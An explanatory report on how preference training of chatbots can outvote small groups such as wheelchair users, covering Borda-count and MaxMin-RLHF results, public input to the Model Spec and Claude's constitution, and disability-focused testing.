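Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also get their specification from written requirements, training and tests. OpenAI has published its written requirements, the Model Spec, since 2024. The equivalent for Anthropic's Claude is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Both documents describe how a model should behave, including when instructions conflict. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because real use includes a long tail of situations that no training can cover.

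Much of a language model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer trains a separate reward model to give higher scores to the answers that raters pick, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

### How 95 raters outvote five

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about how to get from a station to a museum. Answer A gives only the shortest route, which includes a flight of steps. Answer B gives the same route and a step-free one. The 95 raters who can climb steps prefer A because it is quicker to read. The other five use wheelchairs and prefer B because they cannot use the route in A.

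A standard reward model gives the answers scores a and b so that

chance that a rater prefers A = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

To match the 95%, a must exceed b by ln 19, or about 2.9. The reward model has no information about who the raters are, so it learns only that A is much better.

The next step can widen the gap. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and β is the strength of that penalty. If the model used to give A and B equally often, then after training the ratio of A to B is ideally

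e^((a − b)/β)

With β = 1 the ratio is 19 to 1, the same as among the raters. With β = 0.5 it is 361 to 1, so a user would get the answer with the step-free route less than 0.3% of the time, even though wheelchair users were 5% of the raters.

The comparisons also omit how much each person has at stake. If A saves each of the 95 raters ten seconds of reading but sends each of the five on a 20-minute detour, it wastes over six times as much time as it saves. The votes would be the same if A delayed each of the five by only ten seconds.

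### What the Borda result proves

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this kind of training ranks answers by Borda count when raters differ in ways that are missing from the model's input. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up, so real training follows the rule only roughly.

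Borda count follows the majority when there are two answers, but with more, the result depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the 95 raters rank A first and B second, while the five wheelchair users rank B first and A last, because A leaves them at the foot of a staircase. With three answers, A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.525. B's score rises as the list grows, because every rater ranks B above the added answers. With 21 answers, B scores 0.9525 and wins. Whether the wheelchair users get a usable route therefore depends partly on how many other answers the developer included. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking an answer last when they only mildly dislike it.

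Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. In the museum example, this is because the same votes fit both a ten-second loss and a 20-minute one. Preference training does rank answers by average benefit in some cases, such as when raters differ only by random noise that is similar for every answer. It can get this ranking wrong when a few people have far more at stake on one answer.

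One hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on user feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

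As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. Half the comparisons in their dataset were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with no labels to distinguish them. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. A model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

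A cautious model of this kind might mark down answer A because five people find it useless, though a 5% minority would be harder to detect than an even split. It would also mark down answers that a few people hate for bad reasons. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so developers would still have to decide which objections are legitimate.

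### What one reward cannot do

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, asked how far a single reward must be from what a particular group wants. They proved that the distance between the parameters of the shared reward and those of the group's own reward is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the raters, D is a limit on the size of the reward model's features, and ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of other groups. They then derived a similar minimum for how far the finished language model falls short of one trained for that group alone.

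If a group shrinks from half of the raters to 5%, 1 − η rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If it shrinks further to 0.1%, 1 − η rises only to 0.999. For small groups, this minimum therefore depends much more on how different their needs are than on how rare they are.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, meaning that a single reward cannot be best for a group whose preferences are different enough. It doesn't prove that the group gets bad answers, because second best may be adequate. Any model that answers everyone the same way, including the one they propose, also has to compromise.

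Their method sorts raters into groups by training several reward models and assigning each rater to the model that best explains their choices. It retrains each model on its assigned raters, then repeats the assignment and retraining. It then trains the language model to improve results for whichever group is worst off at each step, much like worst-group training for detectors. Nobody has to label the groups, but the developer must choose how many to look for. If the developer chooses two, the method might split raters by whether they like long answers and leave the wheelchair users divided between the groups.

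### A minority left worse off

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect on simulated users, with GPT-4 playing raters from two groups with different preferences. They varied the groups' sizes and checked how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. They also trained a language model on that reward and had GPT-4 judge, by the minority's preferences, whether its answers beat the original model's. The "everyone" column, calculated for this report, averages the two groups' results, weighted by group size.

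| Majority to minority | Correct for majority | Correct for minority | Correct for everyone | Minority's win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% | 45.1% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model was less accurate for the minority than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy was still slightly higher than when the groups were equal, so a developer who looked only at that score would see no problem.

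The last column suggests that training made the model worse for the minority. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so it could be off by about 14 points. But the minority's win rate at 10:1 was also below 50% on the two other pairs of groups that Chakraborty and colleagues tested. With their method, the minority's win rate was between 55% and 60% on all three pairs, and the majority did no worse than under the single reward at 10:1.

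An earlier experiment in the same paper used a small model, GPT-2. The majority wanted positive film reviews, and a minority of 20% preferred short answers. Some people need short answers, such as those who listen to every answer through a screen reader. Ordinary training produced positive but long-winded text, while the researchers' method produced text that was positive and short. The two groups' wishes were compatible, as in the museum example, where B works for everyone. Ordinary training missed the compromise because the majority had no reason to prefer short text.

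These experiments show how training can treat a minority, but not how often real people with unusual speech or writing get worse answers from today's chatbots. To measure that, a developer would need those people's conversations with chatbots and their judgements of the answers.

Both proofs concern a reward that ignores who is asking. More recent work at OpenAI has moved away from the idea that one way of answering can suit everybody. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone" and suggests that future models could have several sets of defaults. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. The new version also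 drops most detailed rules on style, so that style can adapt to each person. A model that remembers a user needs step-free routes no longer has to give all 100 people the same answer.

### Public input

Developers have also asked the public what the written requirements should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organisers wanted a sample that roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and geography, but they did not list disability.

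The resulting constitution nevertheless included a principle favouring answers that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on this constitution with one trained on principles that Anthropic had written. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. A majority can therefore vote to protect a small group, at least in general terms. But a principle about accessibility doesn't include the fact that a route with steps is useless to some people. Somebody has to supply that detail in the text, the training data or the conversation.

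OpenAI's 2025 exercise was closer to preference training. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranking four answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and software turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, but did not check the final wording with participants.

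An average of 80% gives little information about small groups. If 5% of participants had always disagreed with the Spec, the rest would have needed to agree only 84% of the time to produce the same average. OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared, and left disagreements for later research. That is a sensible way to start, but it filters out views that only a few people hold.

It is unclear how many people from small groups took part. OpenAI describes the participants as varied in age, gender, race, education and use of AI, but that description does not mention disability. Participants could write their explanations in their own language but had to be able to read English, which excluded people who use a chatbot by voice because they cannot read. Even a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody with a trait found in one person in 1,000. If one such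 person had taken part, they would have seen at most 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen in advance.

Larger surveys can include more people from small groups. Anthropic (2026) asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. A random sample of that size would include about 81 people with a one-in-1,000 trait. But a survey of users leaves out anyone who gave up on the chatbot because it didn't work for them, just as crash records leave out wheelchair users who avoid dangerous junctions.

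Employees still write most of the text in both companies' documents. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company also accepts public feedback. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked people where they disagreed with the October version. Askell and colleagues thank external reviewers as well as Anthropic staff in the acknowledgements of their constitution.

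To comment on either document, people have to read it. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude, and acknowledges that the text favours precision over accessibility. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* includes the objection that Anthropic should have produced a version better suited to the public if it considers the text hard for them to follow. A plain-language version would matter most to people with learning disabilities, who may have needs that nobody at the company has thought of.

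### Asking the person

With language models, as with self-driving cars, averaging test results can hide problems that affect small groups, and so can leaving those groups out of the tests. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests meant to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible with a small number of representative examples. These tests are useful for checking that a model follows each rule in ordinary cases. But a representative question about directions would probably come from someone who can climb steps, so the tests could miss bad directions given to people who can't. OpenAI also has tests for particular subjects, and could add questions from disabled people to those.

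The examples in the Spec have a similar weakness. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A driving test would have the same fault if any attentive driver could pass all its scenarios.

The big difference from driving is that a chatbot can ask whether someone needs to avoid steps, whereas a car cannot find out from Adam which way he is about to roll. Under the October 2026 Spec, a model should ask for clarification when it needs to. The text that Mowshowitz quotes also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The strangers who turn Adam's wheelchair round make that mistake, and it would help him if they asked first.

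Users can also reveal the difference themselves, for example by writing "I use a wheelchair" in their question. The reward model can then learn that B is the better answer to that question, but it still needs examples to learn from. If one conversation in 1,000 mentions a wheelchair and the raters who judge it all walk, they may reward an answer that sounds considerate but sends the person to a lift that is too small.

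Asking also has drawbacks. A chatbot that checked everyone's needs before giving directions would ask 95 out of 100 people a pointless question, when it could simply give answer B. Users may not know that they should mention a disability, or may not want to. If the chatbot remembers a user's disability, the user doesn't have to mention it again, but the company then holds a record of it, and Moura's concerns about surveillance apply. If a voice assistant cannot understand Adam's speech, it may not understand his answer to a question either.

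A chatbot's answer can affect people who are not in the conversation. If a landlord asks it to draft rules banning large items from a hallway, a tenant who parks a mobility scooter there is in the same position as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. The chatbot can ask the landlord whether anyone needs the space, but it cannot ask the tenant.

Harm from language models is also harder to count. A collision has a time, a place and usually a police or company report, but a student who never hears about the Pell Grant does not know there is anything to complain about. There is no equivalent of injuries per million miles, and a satisfaction score would mostly reflect the users who were happy with shorter answers.

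However, staged tests are much easier to run on a language model. A developer could collect 300 real questions from wheelchair users and run them all in a few minutes after every update, without putting anyone at risk. Wheelchair users would have to help decide what counts as a good answer, because most of the raters in the museum example would have passed answer A.
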